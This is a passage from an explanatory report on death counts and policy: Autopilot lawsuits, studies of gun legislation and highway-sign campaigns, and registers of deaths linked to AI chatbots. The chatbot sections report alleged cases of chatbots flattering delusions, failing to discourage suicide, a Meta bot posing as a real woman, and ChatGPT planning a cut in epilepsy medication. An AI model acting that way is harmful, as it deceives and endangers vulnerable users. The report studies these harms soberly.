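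In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for the death of Naibel Benavides, whom a Tesla on Autopilot had struck in 2019. The driver had dropped his phone and had his foot on the accelerator, much like the driver in Katy. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had tried to keep crash data out of the case, according to Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), but an expert for the family recovered it from the car's computer. The verdict against Tesla, over one death and one serious injury, was about two-fifths of the $594.5 million that GM's fund had offered on 399 claims. Tesla settled two other Autopilot lawsuits the month after the verdict.

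Across the three companies, defect findings and evidence from lawsuits explain the recalls and payments much better than any death total. This fits the law, which requires NHTSA to show a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. A few similar crashes can be enough, and sometimes no deaths are necessary. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Punitive damages depend largely on what the company knew and did, which can't be determined from a death total.

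The Pinto is the best evidence that a published death count can have an effect, though even there the count probably did more to restart an investigation than to decide its outcome. A register of individual deaths can also connect a particular crash with records that only the company holds. One of Electrek's nine cases is the death of a teacher in Batavia, Illinois, in a Tesla that was turning left. Tesla has the video of the crash, and county prosecutors are now reviewing the case.

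## Measured effects of death counts on lawmakers, donors and drivers

The 1966 vehicle safety law and the Pinto recall each had several causes, so neither can show how much a published number matters by itself. To try to isolate the effect, researchers have compared states that had a mass shooting with states that did not, given people either statistics or one child's story before asking for money, and studied highway signs that displayed the year's road deaths in some weeks but not in others. Only the highway signs carried a running death tally like the ones campaigners publish.

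### Lawmakers after mass shootings

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers gun legislation in all fifty states from 1990 to 2014, a total of 20,409 bills introduced and 3,199 laws. It also lists 169 mass shootings since 1989, under a much narrower definition than the Gun Violence Archive's. A shooting counted only if at least four people other than the shooter died, at least three of the dead were neither relatives nor partners of the shooter, and the incident was unconnected with gangs, drugs or other crime.

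They then compared the change in the number of gun bills in a state in the year after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. It works only if the timing of a shooting is unrelated to what the legislature was about to do anyway. That seems reasonable here. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, only unemployment was significantly associated with a higher chance of a shooting, and earlier gun bills and laws did not predict one. The researchers also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random 1,000 times and found no sign that their method was producing false effects.

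A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills by about 15 percent, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number of bills by 2.3 percent. News coverage may explain part of this. An hour of gun-related stories on the three big networks' evening news in the ten days after a shooting was associated with a 13 percent increase in bills. But the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so the effects of deaths and coverage are hard to separate.

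These results measure the effect of events rather than tallies. Luca and colleagues did not check whether the legislators had seen a death count or cared about one. Their closest evidence on tallies is a comparison with ordinary gun homicides, whose yearly rate is the kind of figure an official count tracks. They estimated that it would take about 125 deaths in separate homicides to prompt as many bills as one death in a mass shooting.

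That ratio is very imprecise. Ordinary homicides don't occur at random the way mass shootings seem to, so whatever increases them may also affect what legislators do. The victims also differ, and lawmakers may have responded to who they were as well as how they died. But even if the ratio is several times too high, the gap is still large. Mass shootings under this definition caused about 0.13 percent of gun deaths. The result is consistent with Kingdon's distinction between indicators and focusing events, and with the contrast between Pittsburgh's 526 scattered deaths and the 146 at the Triangle factory.

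### What the legislatures passed

An additional bill can either loosen or tighten gun rules. Eight people hired for the study read summaries of the laws to determine which each one did, without knowing the state, the year or the party in power. The results depended heavily on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
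|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11%, not significant |
| Gun laws passed | +32% | +7%, not significant |
| Laws loosening gun rules | +115% | Fall, not significant |
| Laws tightening gun rules | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The failure to find more tightening is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Two people coded each law, and they agreed only 52 percent of the time. The analysis of direction used only the laws that both coders called tightening or both called loosening, which were 37 percent of the total, and its estimates for tightening were imprecise. When the researchers looked only at shootings that killed ten or more people, they found a significant increase in tightening under both parties, but this result rests on 11 cases, each covering one state in one year.

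After the Parkland school shooting, which killed 17, Florida's Republican legislature both tightened and loosened gun laws. Within a month it raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21, and the next year it let teachers carry guns in school. A representative defended the second law by arguing that armed "good guys" would stop the bad ones.

The most likely explanation for the results in the table is that attention lets a majority pass what it already wanted. Luca and colleagues cite earlier research in which opponents of gun control were more likely than supporters to write letters or give money for their cause. They also found that the response was no larger where more people owned guns, so gun ownership doesn't seem to drive it.

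The design can miss much of the response to the best-known shootings because it subtracts any change that happens in every state at once. If Sandy Hook led legislators across the country to introduce gun bills, the estimate would leave out most of that response. It also leaves out Congress. For both reasons, the full effect of mass shootings on lawmaking could be larger than 15 percent.

Later studies of elections have produced conflicting results. In 2022 the political scientists Laura García-Montoya, Ana Arjona and Matthew Lacombe reported that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by nearly five percentage points in counties that had a school shooting. Hans Hassell and John Holbein reanalyzed this kind of data and concluded that the large effects came from failing to account for existing trends in those counties. After correcting for those trends, they found little sign of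 a large shift in votes. The objection is serious because a difference-in-differences estimate means little if counties with and without shootings were already moving apart. Shootings clearly lead legislators to write bills, but it is doubtful that many legislators lose their seats because of them.

### One child or three million

In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published the best-known experiments on numbers and sympathy. They paid people five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi.

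People who read about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, people who read the statistics gave $1.14, and people who read both gave $1.43. Adding the statistics to her story cut the average gift by 40 percent, so campaigners who print a victim's photograph beside the year's death toll may raise less than they would with the photograph alone. In another experiment, people who had just done arithmetic gave less to Rokia than people who had just answered questions about their feelings, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed. The researchers concluded that people give because they feel for someone, and that calculating interferes with that feeling.

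Slovic had also researched numbness to large numbers. In a 1997 study with David Fetherstonhaugh and others, people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. If people had valued each life equally, they would not have required the same money to save eleven times as many lives. The required share of lives saved also fell, from 60 percent to 34 percent, so people seem to have considered both the number of lives and the proportion. Readers may likewise discount a tally of 11,904 drunk-driving deaths when they compare it with a country of 340 million.

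Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from September 2015, when newspapers printed a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who had drowned on the way to Greece. The war had already killed hundreds of thousands of people. Slovic and colleagues obtained records from a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees and found that average daily donations were about 55 times higher in the week after the photograph than in the week before. Donations fell back over the following weeks. This was not a randomized experiment, and the refugee crisis was already front-page news in Sweden, but it is hard to think of another cause for so sudden a jump.

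The laboratory effect has held up much less well. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 estimates of how much more people help an identified victim and got a correlation of 0.05, which would account for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The effect was clearest for a single poor child shown in a photograph. Then Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated two of the 2007 experiments online with about 1,000 Americans and found no difference between responses to Rokia and to the statistics. The result may differ because they asked about hypothetical donations, whereas the original participants held real dollar bills, or because readers in the 2020s have seen too many appeals like Rokia's to be moved by another. Still, the replication was much larger than the original, and it's no longer safe to assume that a named victim reliably prompts more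 help than a statistic.

These experiments also differ greatly from a campaign for regulation. Their statistics described hunger and drought, with no manufacturer to blame and no law to demand. A person who keeps the five dollars might still vote for a seat belt law. Vic Langenhoff's campaign in the Netherlands combined one girl's death with a national count of dead children. That combination did poorly in the 2007 experiment, but it doesn't seem to have hurt the campaign. None of the experiments tested anything like the body bags outside Philip Morris or MADD's basketball arena.

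### The death toll on Texas highway signs

In August 2012 the Texas Department of Transportation began showing the year's road deaths on electronic highway signs, with a typical message reading "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". The department announced that it would use more than 700 signs for one week every month to remind drivers to give driving their full attention. At least 27 other states have displayed similar totals.

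It is normally hard to tell whether such messages work. Operators show them when they have nothing more urgent to display, which tends to be when the roads are safer, so a simple comparison would make the messages look more effective than they are. Texas accidentally avoided this problem by showing the toll in the week before its transportation commission's monthly meeting, the date of which has no obvious connection with how dangerous the roads are.

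Hall and Madsen (2020), in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, used this schedule to compare crashes on the same stretch of highway during campaign weeks and the rest of the month. For instance, they compared the number of crashes between 2 and 3 p.m. on the Thursday of a campaign week with the number in the same hour on the month's other Thursdays, adjusting for rain and holidays. They then checked whether this difference was larger or smaller than in the same weeks before August 2012. The final version, published in *Science* in April 2022, covered 880 signs and eight years of crashes, according to Medical Brief's *US highway death toll messages have opposite effect, cause more crashes*.

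Crashes in the 10 kilometers after a sign were 1.35 percent higher in campaign weeks. The signs displayed the death toll for only about 19 minutes of each hour in those weeks, because traffic alerts and other messages often took priority. In other weeks they displayed it for about one minute, so the difference was 30 percent of the hour. If the effect is proportional to display time, showing the toll all the time would raise crashes by 1.35/0.30, or 4.5 percent. Earlier research suggests that raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour does about as much harm.

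Two placebo tests supported the result. In the first, crashes did not rise during campaign weeks on the road before a sign, where drivers haven't read it yet. They should have risen there too if those weeks were more dangerous for some other reason. This test could use only a quarter of the signs, mostly at the edges of cities or in the country, because elsewhere the road before one sign is the road after another. The second test covered January 2010 to July 2012, before the messages started, and crashes near the signs were no more common in the weeks before commission meetings than in other weeks.

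Some details fit less well. In the 2020 draft, crashes were already up by 5.9 percent on the Sunday before the campaign week officially began, when the available logs show only 7 or 8 percent of signs displaying the toll. If each sign's effect is 4.5 percent, even displaying the toll on every sign in Texas would not produce a rise that large. Hall and Madsen suspect that the logs, most of them from 2016 and 2017, miss many early starts in previous years. Chance may also have contributed, since the estimate for a single day is noisy. They also found about 2 percent more crashes across the whole state in campaign weeks, but almost all of that came from the same weeks having been unusually safe before 2012, so the statewide result is much less convincing than the one for roads near the signs.

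The study could not detect an effect on deaths, because fewer than six crashes in a thousand are fatal. Its estimate that the messages caused 2,600 extra crashes and 16 extra deaths a year in Texas assumes that fatal crashes rose by the same percentage as other crashes. Like the smoking total, the figure of 16 counts attributable deaths that nobody can identify individually, but the evidence for it is weaker.

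### Why a number might cause crashes

Hall and Madsen think the messages distract drivers. Someone who reads a shocking figure while changing lanes in heavy traffic has less attention for the other cars.

The best evidence for this is that the effect varied with the size of the number. Crashes fell when the displayed toll was in the lowest quarter of its range and rose by nearly twice as much when it was in the highest quarter. Texas showed the previous year's full total in January and reset the count each February, and the effect dropped by 11 percentage points between the two months. Weather and traffic don't usually change enough in that time to explain such a drop, and the sign's wording stayed the same apart from the number.

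Other findings are consistent with this. The harm was greater on complicated roads and where several signs were close together. Multi-vehicle crashes increased by 1.6 percent, while single-vehicle crashes did not change significantly. Hall and Madsen interpret this as a sign of small lapses, such as drifting out of a lane, rather than large ones, such as driving off the road. When signs showed alerts about missing children and older people, which also give drivers something to read, crashes rose by a statistically insignificant 0.5 percent.

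Drivers didn't drive more safely in the days after a campaign week, which counts against the hope that the toll frightens people first and makes them careful later. They also didn't get used to the messages over five years. This counts against the idea that drivers relaxed because they had expected a higher toll, since they would have learned the real figure after a few months. Hall and Madsen could not completely rule out two other possibilities. If only some drivers slow down when they read the sign, the difference in speeds could cause crashes. Some drivers may also go faster because they think others are being more careful, though that fits poorly with how quickly the effect faded.

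TxDOT rejected the study, arguing in a statement printed in *How safe are the electronic safety signs on Texas highways?* (2022) that there were "too many unknowns to draw any firm conclusions", including the assumptions about driver psychology. The same news report gave the increase as 8 percent, which is the top of the range in the 2020 draft, not the published result. Gerald Ullman, an engineer at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute who reviewed the study, said that people struggle to know what to do with large numbers and that drivers look to these signs for information they are supposed to act on. A driver can respond to "Lane closed ahead" but can't do anything in particular about 1,669 deaths.

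Ullman's point also limits how widely the Texas result applies. Drivers there read the death toll while traveling at highway speed, but reading the same figure in a newspaper or a committee report poses no risk of a collision. The National Safety Council's holiday forecasts reach most people before they set out, so we can't tell from the Texas study whether those forecasts help or do nothing.

### Other states and the rules for signs

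No other available study repeats the Texas test with death totals alone. *Effectiveness of Crash Fact/Safety Message Signs on Dynamic Message Signs* (Savolainen, Gates and colleagues, 2021) examined 202 freeway signs in Michigan, where the state had displayed its death toll since 2013. The number of crashes past a sign did not differ significantly with how often it showed safety messages. But the study grouped the death toll with all other safety messages, including jokes and seat belt reminders, and the signs differed in other ways too. Messages about speeding were associated with fewer speeding crashes, but made virtually no difference to drivers' speeds measured on the road. In a statewide survey, only a quarter of people said that safety messages had improved their driving.

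Cardazzi (2021), in *Messaging and Driving*, studied road signs in Virginia, which carried slogans such as "Click It or Ticket". The slogans were no riskier than the usual travel times and toll prices. Signs that switched between two or more pages of text were riskier, and Cardazzi estimated that they caused 1,875 extra crashes a year, about 1.5 percent of the state's total. He suggested that the switching might explain why safety messages had seemed harmful elsewhere. It can't easily explain why the effect in Texas changed with the death count shown, though both results are consistent with drivers having limited attention.

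Federal officials had turned against displaying the toll before the *Science* article appeared. *MUTCD* (Kehrli, 2021), a memorandum dated January 4, 2021, interpreted the national manual on traffic signs and listed statistics "such as highway fatalities" among inappropriate uses of electronic signs. Kehrli, who directed the Federal Highway Administration's office of transportation operations, relied not on crash data but on the general principles that a sign should tell drivers something relevant to the road ahead and that drivers stop paying attention to signs that don't. TxDOT said in May 2022 that it had not shown death totals "for quite some time", so the study probably did not end the practice there.

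At least one state has since put the advice in its manual. Caltrans' *California MUTCD 2026 Edition* (2026), which adapts the 2023 federal edition, says that safety campaigns should not display statistical information on these signs. This is a recommendation, not a binding standard. The manual's preferred messages name a rule and a penalty, such as "Impaired drivers lose license + jail".

Iowa, by contrast, was posting a new safety message every Friday with the year's death toll so far when The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported on the Texas study. The state had begun putting safety messages on its highway signs in August 2013. By the time of the article, Hall and Madsen had written to all 28 states that displayed death tolls to propose collaborating on further research, but none had replied.

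## How deaths linked to AI chatbots are counted

In early March 2026, a website called LLMDeathCount listed 23 people who had died after they, or in some cases the person who killed them, used a chatbot. LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The site is an activist count in the form of a case register, like the volunteers' list of fatal Tesla crashes. Several other lists and databases cover some of the same deaths. Nobody can check these tallies against an official count, because death certificates don't record conversations with chatbots.

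### The lists

LLMDeathCount's creator, brianpeiris, wrote in *LLMDeathCount.com*, a post on the forum Lemmy, that the site was meant to remember the dead and "call out the dangers of AI that claims to be intelligent". *LLM deaths reach 23 after man dies* (2026), a news article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, describes the list as of March 2026. The deaths, most of them suicides, occurred between March 2023 and February 2026, and the victims were 13 to 83 years old. The site linked 16 deaths to ChatGPT, two to Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, and one each to chatbots from Chai and Meta. It had just added the first death linked to Google's Gemini.

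The article calls all 23 "deaths caused by" LLMs, but its entries don't support that claim for every death. Judging by the dates, the two most recent were men in Seoul whom a woman allegedly poisoned after asking ChatGPT whether mixing drugs and alcohol could be fatal. She could probably have found that out from a search engine. The entry before those is for a student who had joined a TikTok trend in which people asked a chatbot to list their flaws.

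Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a broader list, which includes any death in which someone has cited a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor. By November 2026, it included about 40 deaths. Nearly half of these people were killed, or allegedly killed, by a chatbot user. Eight of them died in a single mass shooting in British Columbia, where the shooter's link to ChatGPT was an account that its maker, OpenAI, had banned months earlier. Another entry covers two students whose suspected killer had asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body.

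The DeathBench proposal, posted on the crowdfunding site Manifund, describes a stricter register. Its founder, who works on it alone, wants an "easily fact-checkable public index" of deaths caused by AI, with a methodology conservative enough that companies' PR teams can't easily dismiss it. The founder wants the index to be known as trustworthy before the first AI disaster with mass casualties. The proposal gives no death total. It limits the project to providing information for now, but does not rule out lobbying later.

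The Pinto case is a good argument for this caution, since Ford's defenders spent decades debunking the figure of 500 deaths. But it is very hard to show that a suicide was "caused by AI". DeathBench might have only a handful of entries if it applied that standard strictly, and it would closely resemble existing lists if it relaxed the standard to "linked to".

Reporters keep their own running totals. Futurism, a technology news site, at one point counted nine publicly reported deaths tied to ChatGPT. It also reported a physician's remark that this was four times the number tied to Charged Lemonade, a caffeinated drink from the restaurant chain Panera. The comparison doesn't account for how many people used each product. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and far fewer could ever have drunk the lemonade.

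### The incident databases

Two larger databases record AI failures of every kind, fatal or not. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and label news articles.

The monitor's entry on a murder-suicide in Connecticut, OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025), shows how the labeling works. Under each article, software adds an explanation of why the event qualifies. For a Turkish news story, it wrote that ChatGPT's agreement with the man's delusions "played a pivotal role in the chain of events". The software works only from the article, so if a newspaper overstates the chatbot's part in a death, the label will too. A second entry, OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* (2025), dated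 a day later, covers the same case and a teenager's suicide. A third, OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits* (2026), describes a general pattern of harm rather than one event, and includes a notice that the monitor's information does not represent the OECD's official views.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tested both databases by trying to count conversations with American users in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD monitor. Removing duplicates and articles that weren't about a particular person left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

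The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both about suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and three were composite stories, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. When the researchers' software estimated the number of harmful conversations behind the entries, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from two composite entries.

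Adding the databases together also counts some people twice. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) finds that each database has a record of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI.

| Tally | Who keeps it | Which deaths it includes | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDeathCount | One volunteer | Deaths tied to chatbot conversations, including killings | 23 (March 2026) |
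| Wikipedia's list | Volunteer editors | Deaths in which someone cites a chatbot as a factor | About 40 (November 2026) |
| DeathBench | One founder | Deaths "caused by AI", judged conservatively | None in the proposal |
| AI Incident Database | A nonprofit, with public submissions | Harm from any AI system | 2 people in 2024, 6 in 2025 (US suicide and self-harm, not all fatal) |
| OECD monitor | Software that reads the news | Harm or potential harm from any AI system | 1 case in 2024, 3 in 2025 (same question, after cleaning) |

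### Deaths that chatbot lists leave out

Chatbots are involved in a small share of the fatal incidents on record. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched the two databases and a third, the AIAAIC Repository, for words such as "dead", "fatal" and "suicide", and sorted the results into five categories.

- Robots made up the largest group, with more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 involved autonomous vehicles, mostly Teslas, and about 15 involved robotic weapons or other military uses.
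- Essential services included a gunfire detector that figured in a fatal police raid and a system for ranking patients who need a liver transplant.
- Hazardous guidance was mostly navigation apps that had sent people to their deaths.
- Algorithmic recommendations covered deaths that people blamed on content promoted by TikTok, Instagram or YouTube.
- Conversational agents included two suicides.

Tuovinen did the sorting alone and called the findings tentative. The robot total is too high as a count of AI deaths, since many industrial robots follow ordinary programming and surgeons operate surgical robots by remote control. In many of the Tesla crashes, it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. The chatbot total is badly out of date because the search dates from around March 2025, and most of the deaths on today's lists happened or became public after that.

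A headline about "AI deaths" that rests on LLMDeathCount leaves out deaths linked to driver assistance, of which NHTSA's review of Autopilot alone covered 29. It also leaves out deaths linked to military targeting software. No comparable register of these exists, and people dispute both how many there were and how much the software contributed.

### Who has the transcripts

The best evidence about a chatbot's role in a death is the conversation, but the DeathBench proposal points out that usually only the family, their lawyers and the company have it.

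Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Of the 61 articles with complete data, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and one cited police or medical documents. The usual causal word was "alleged". (The review describes these 61 as cases, but there were only 36 cases, so a death that several newspapers covered must count several times in its percentages.)

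The public sees only selected parts of the chat logs. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) analyzes the language of complaints that families filed between August and November 2025 over five deaths. It acknowledges that lawyers chose the excerpts to support their arguments. OpenAI was also selective when it responded to the suit from Adam Raine's family, saying that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' accounts could be accurate because the conversations went on for months.

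Selected excerpts can establish that a chatbot wrote a particular sentence to a suicidal person, but not how typical the sentence was or whether it affected that person. Researchers have very few complete logs they could use to find out. Tech Policy Press describes two studies of delusional conversations that analyzed nearly 400,000 messages, but the messages came from only 19 people.

Many deaths linked to AI chatbots are probably never counted. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents found the conversations five months after she died. If they hadn't looked, her suicide would have had no known connection to AI.

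### Ninety thousand deaths with no chatbot effect

More than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that is roughly 9 per 100,000. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, and that using them has no effect at all on suicide. The expected number of suicides among users is then

1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 a year.

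This assumes that the same billion people use chatbots all year and that they die by suicide at the world's average rate. The second assumption is doubtful. Small children rarely use chatbots and almost never die by suicide, which raises the rate among users. The American rate is about 14 per 100,000, and about 18 percent of ChatGPT's users are in the United States. If the same share of all billion chatbot users were in the United States, the figure would be closer to 96,000. Other differences between users and nonusers could raise or lower the figure, but only an enormous error would bring it near 23.

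So a list of deaths doesn't prove that chatbots cause suicides. Some of those 90,000 people would have talked to a chatbot about dying simply because people talk to chatbots about all sorts of things. If, to use invented numbers, one in 20 did so and the chatbot responded terribly to one in 100 of those, there would be 45 appalling transcripts a year. That is more than LLMDeathCount found in three years, and there would be that many even if none of the responses changed the outcome.

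By the same arithmetic, a company can't use the list's shortness as a defense. If chatbots raised or lowered their users' risk of suicide by 1 percent, there would be 900 more or fewer deaths a year. A list of 23 is compatible with either, because it depends on which families search a phone and then talk to a reporter or a lawyer. National statistics wouldn't settle the matter either, because an effect of 1 or 2 percent could easily be hidden by ordinary changes in the suicide rate. The American rate rose 5 percent between 2020 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT came out.

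The base-rate argument doesn't account for every death in the tallies. A 76-year-old New Jersey man died after a fall while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman and invited him to visit. He probably would not have made that trip otherwise. According to her parents' lawsuit, a woman in Seattle died of a seizure after ChatGPT drew up a plan for reducing her epilepsy medication. In cases like these, the chatbot's role is specific enough to investigate one death at a time, much as engineers could examine an ignition switch. A chatbot's role in a suicide is harder to establish because suicide has so many other causes.

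### Users in crisis

The companies have data that could narrow the uncertainty, and OpenAI has published a little of it. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and some users are in both groups. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by early 2026, so 0.15 percent would be about 1.35 million people a week.

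The weekly figure counts people in distress and doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made them better or worse. It isn't surprisingly high, since about 5 percent of American adults report having had serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. Multiplying it by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people will appear week after week.

The 0.15 percent figure is also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its detection system produces false alarms, which can outnumber real cases when the event being counted is rare, as they did in the Education Department's count of school shootings. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15 percent. The system also misses some people who are in danger, so the true share could be higher or lower.

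Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15 percent figure to estimate whether chatbots were becoming safer. They applied it to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot, which gave about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. In OpenAI's tests of successive models, the share of bad responses fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent. Using those shares, they estimated that the number of conversations in which a chatbot responded badly still rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, because the total number of conversations about suicide or self-harm had grown.

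The estimated trend may well be right, but the totals are probably much too high. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The estimate also assumes that users of every other chatbot behave like ChatGPT users, and that the share of users in crisis was the same in January 2024 as in October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for some of this uncertainty, and gave a probability of only 59 percent to their conclusion that the risk per conversation was falling while use was growing.

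### Studies of harm and benefit

No study has yet estimated how many suicides chatbots cause or prevent. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the counseling service Crisis Text Line, concludes that the real-world effect on young people's suicide risk "remains unknown". Most of the research it found tests how a chatbot answers a single message written by a researcher. Chatbots do much worse when someone reveals suicide risk indirectly or gradually, as teenagers often do.

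The nearest thing to an estimate of an effect concerns depression. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analyzed survey data as if they came from a randomized experiment, comparing American adults who used generative AI several times a week or more with similar adults who used it less. At follow-up, the frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. This makes a large average increase in depression unlikely.

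The survey provides much less evidence about suicide. Only 3,109 of the 19,099 people surveyed at the start responded again, and people who had become severely depressed may have been less likely to do so. If frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, there were fewer than 500 of them at follow-up, too few to expect even one suicide in a year. The survey asked about AI use for work, school or personal reasons, so many of the frequent users may never have confided in a chatbot. It also ended in January 2025, before most of the deaths on the lists. The researchers say they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people.

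The evidence that harm to vulnerable people occurs is stronger than the evidence that it is common. Fortune (2026) reports that the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and his team found patients whose delusions or mania appeared to worsen with intensive chatbot use, particularly those with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Some also had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, but the findings it describes on emotional dependence are correlations. Just as people in danger may buy guns, people who are already unwell may turn to chatbots more.

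Surveys of young people report both harm and benefit from chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 13.0 percent of 3,466 American adolescents surveyed said a chatbot had encouraged them to have suicidal thoughts. Only about 60 percent of the sample used chatbots, so if the 13 percent refers to everyone surveyed, it would equal about a fifth of users, which seems too high to take literally. Some respondents may have counted role-playing, or an answer that merely failed to discourage them. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* estimates that 8.2 million Americans, or 19.2 percent of adolescents and young adults, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by 2025, and that 91.7 percent of them found it at least somewhat helpful. But people can like advice that is bad for them, and the survey couldn't include anyone who had died.

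### Illness, lives saved and repeated failures

Critics of the lists point out, often correctly, that many of the dead were already ill. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. About a third mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, as did more than half of the reports from people describing their own experience. But illness doesn't rule out a chatbot effect, because a death may require both, just as a heart attack may require both smoking and a poor diet. A company with hundreds of millions of users also knows that some of them will be ill.

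Death tallies also leave out people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, as one early commenter on LLMDeathCount complained. Gun-rights advocates similarly object that counts of gun deaths leave out defensive gun use. This is a strong objection to treating any of the chatbot lists as a measure of net effect, because more than a million people a week may be discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and it would be surprising if none had been helped. The objection is weaker when a register is meant to find out what went wrong, since investigators don't excuse a faulty airbag just because others worked.

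Others suspect a moral panic, and the news coverage gives some support to that view. The articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed appeared within about four months and focused on the worst outcomes, especially the suicides of minors. Of the 60 articles with data on the point, 51 included calls for regulation. Coverage like this makes a rare event seem common. It also prompts more families to check for chat transcripts, so a list can grow faster than the number of deaths.

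There is a good case for keeping a register even if most of these objections are right. NHTSA opened one of its Tesla investigations after four crashes because they resembled one another, although it didn't know how many miles the cars had driven. Similar chatbot transcripts could also reveal a design failure. The most likely such failure is that chatbots become less safe as a conversation goes on. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) warned that chatbots built to keep people engaged often validate what vulnerable users say.

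Two raters separately judged each of the Human Line Project's reports. They agreed every time on whether a report described a death by suicide, and found four such deaths. They agreed much less often on whether the chatbot in these short accounts had validated the person's beliefs or encouraged harm. Their agreement scores were 0.52 and 0.44 respectively, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

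In most of the 86 reports with a date, the harm reportedly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users, and ChatGPT had also begun to remember earlier conversations. Morrin and colleagues caution that the pattern may only reflect growing use. The group also began collecting reports in August 2025, so people with recent experiences were probably the most likely to respond. The timing can't prove that the update caused harm, but it would give an investigator with access to the company's logs a particular period to examine.

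After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 it reported that its newest models responded as intended more than 95 percent of the time in a set of difficult long conversations. In a later post about giving ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety concerns, OpenAI still called recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". To show whether the fixes are working, a register would need the model version and conversation length for each death. For most of the deaths now on the lists, those details are in transcripts that the public can't see.

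## What governments and AI companies did after the chatbot deaths

By the time LLMDeathCount listed 23 deaths in March 2026, New York and California had passed laws on companion chatbots, and OpenAI and Character.AI had made most of their best-known safety changes. These responses usually came soon after a lawsuit or a detailed public account of one person's death.

### From one lawsuit to 33

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case go ahead. She also treated the app as a product, as K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains.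 The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. But the judge decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim.

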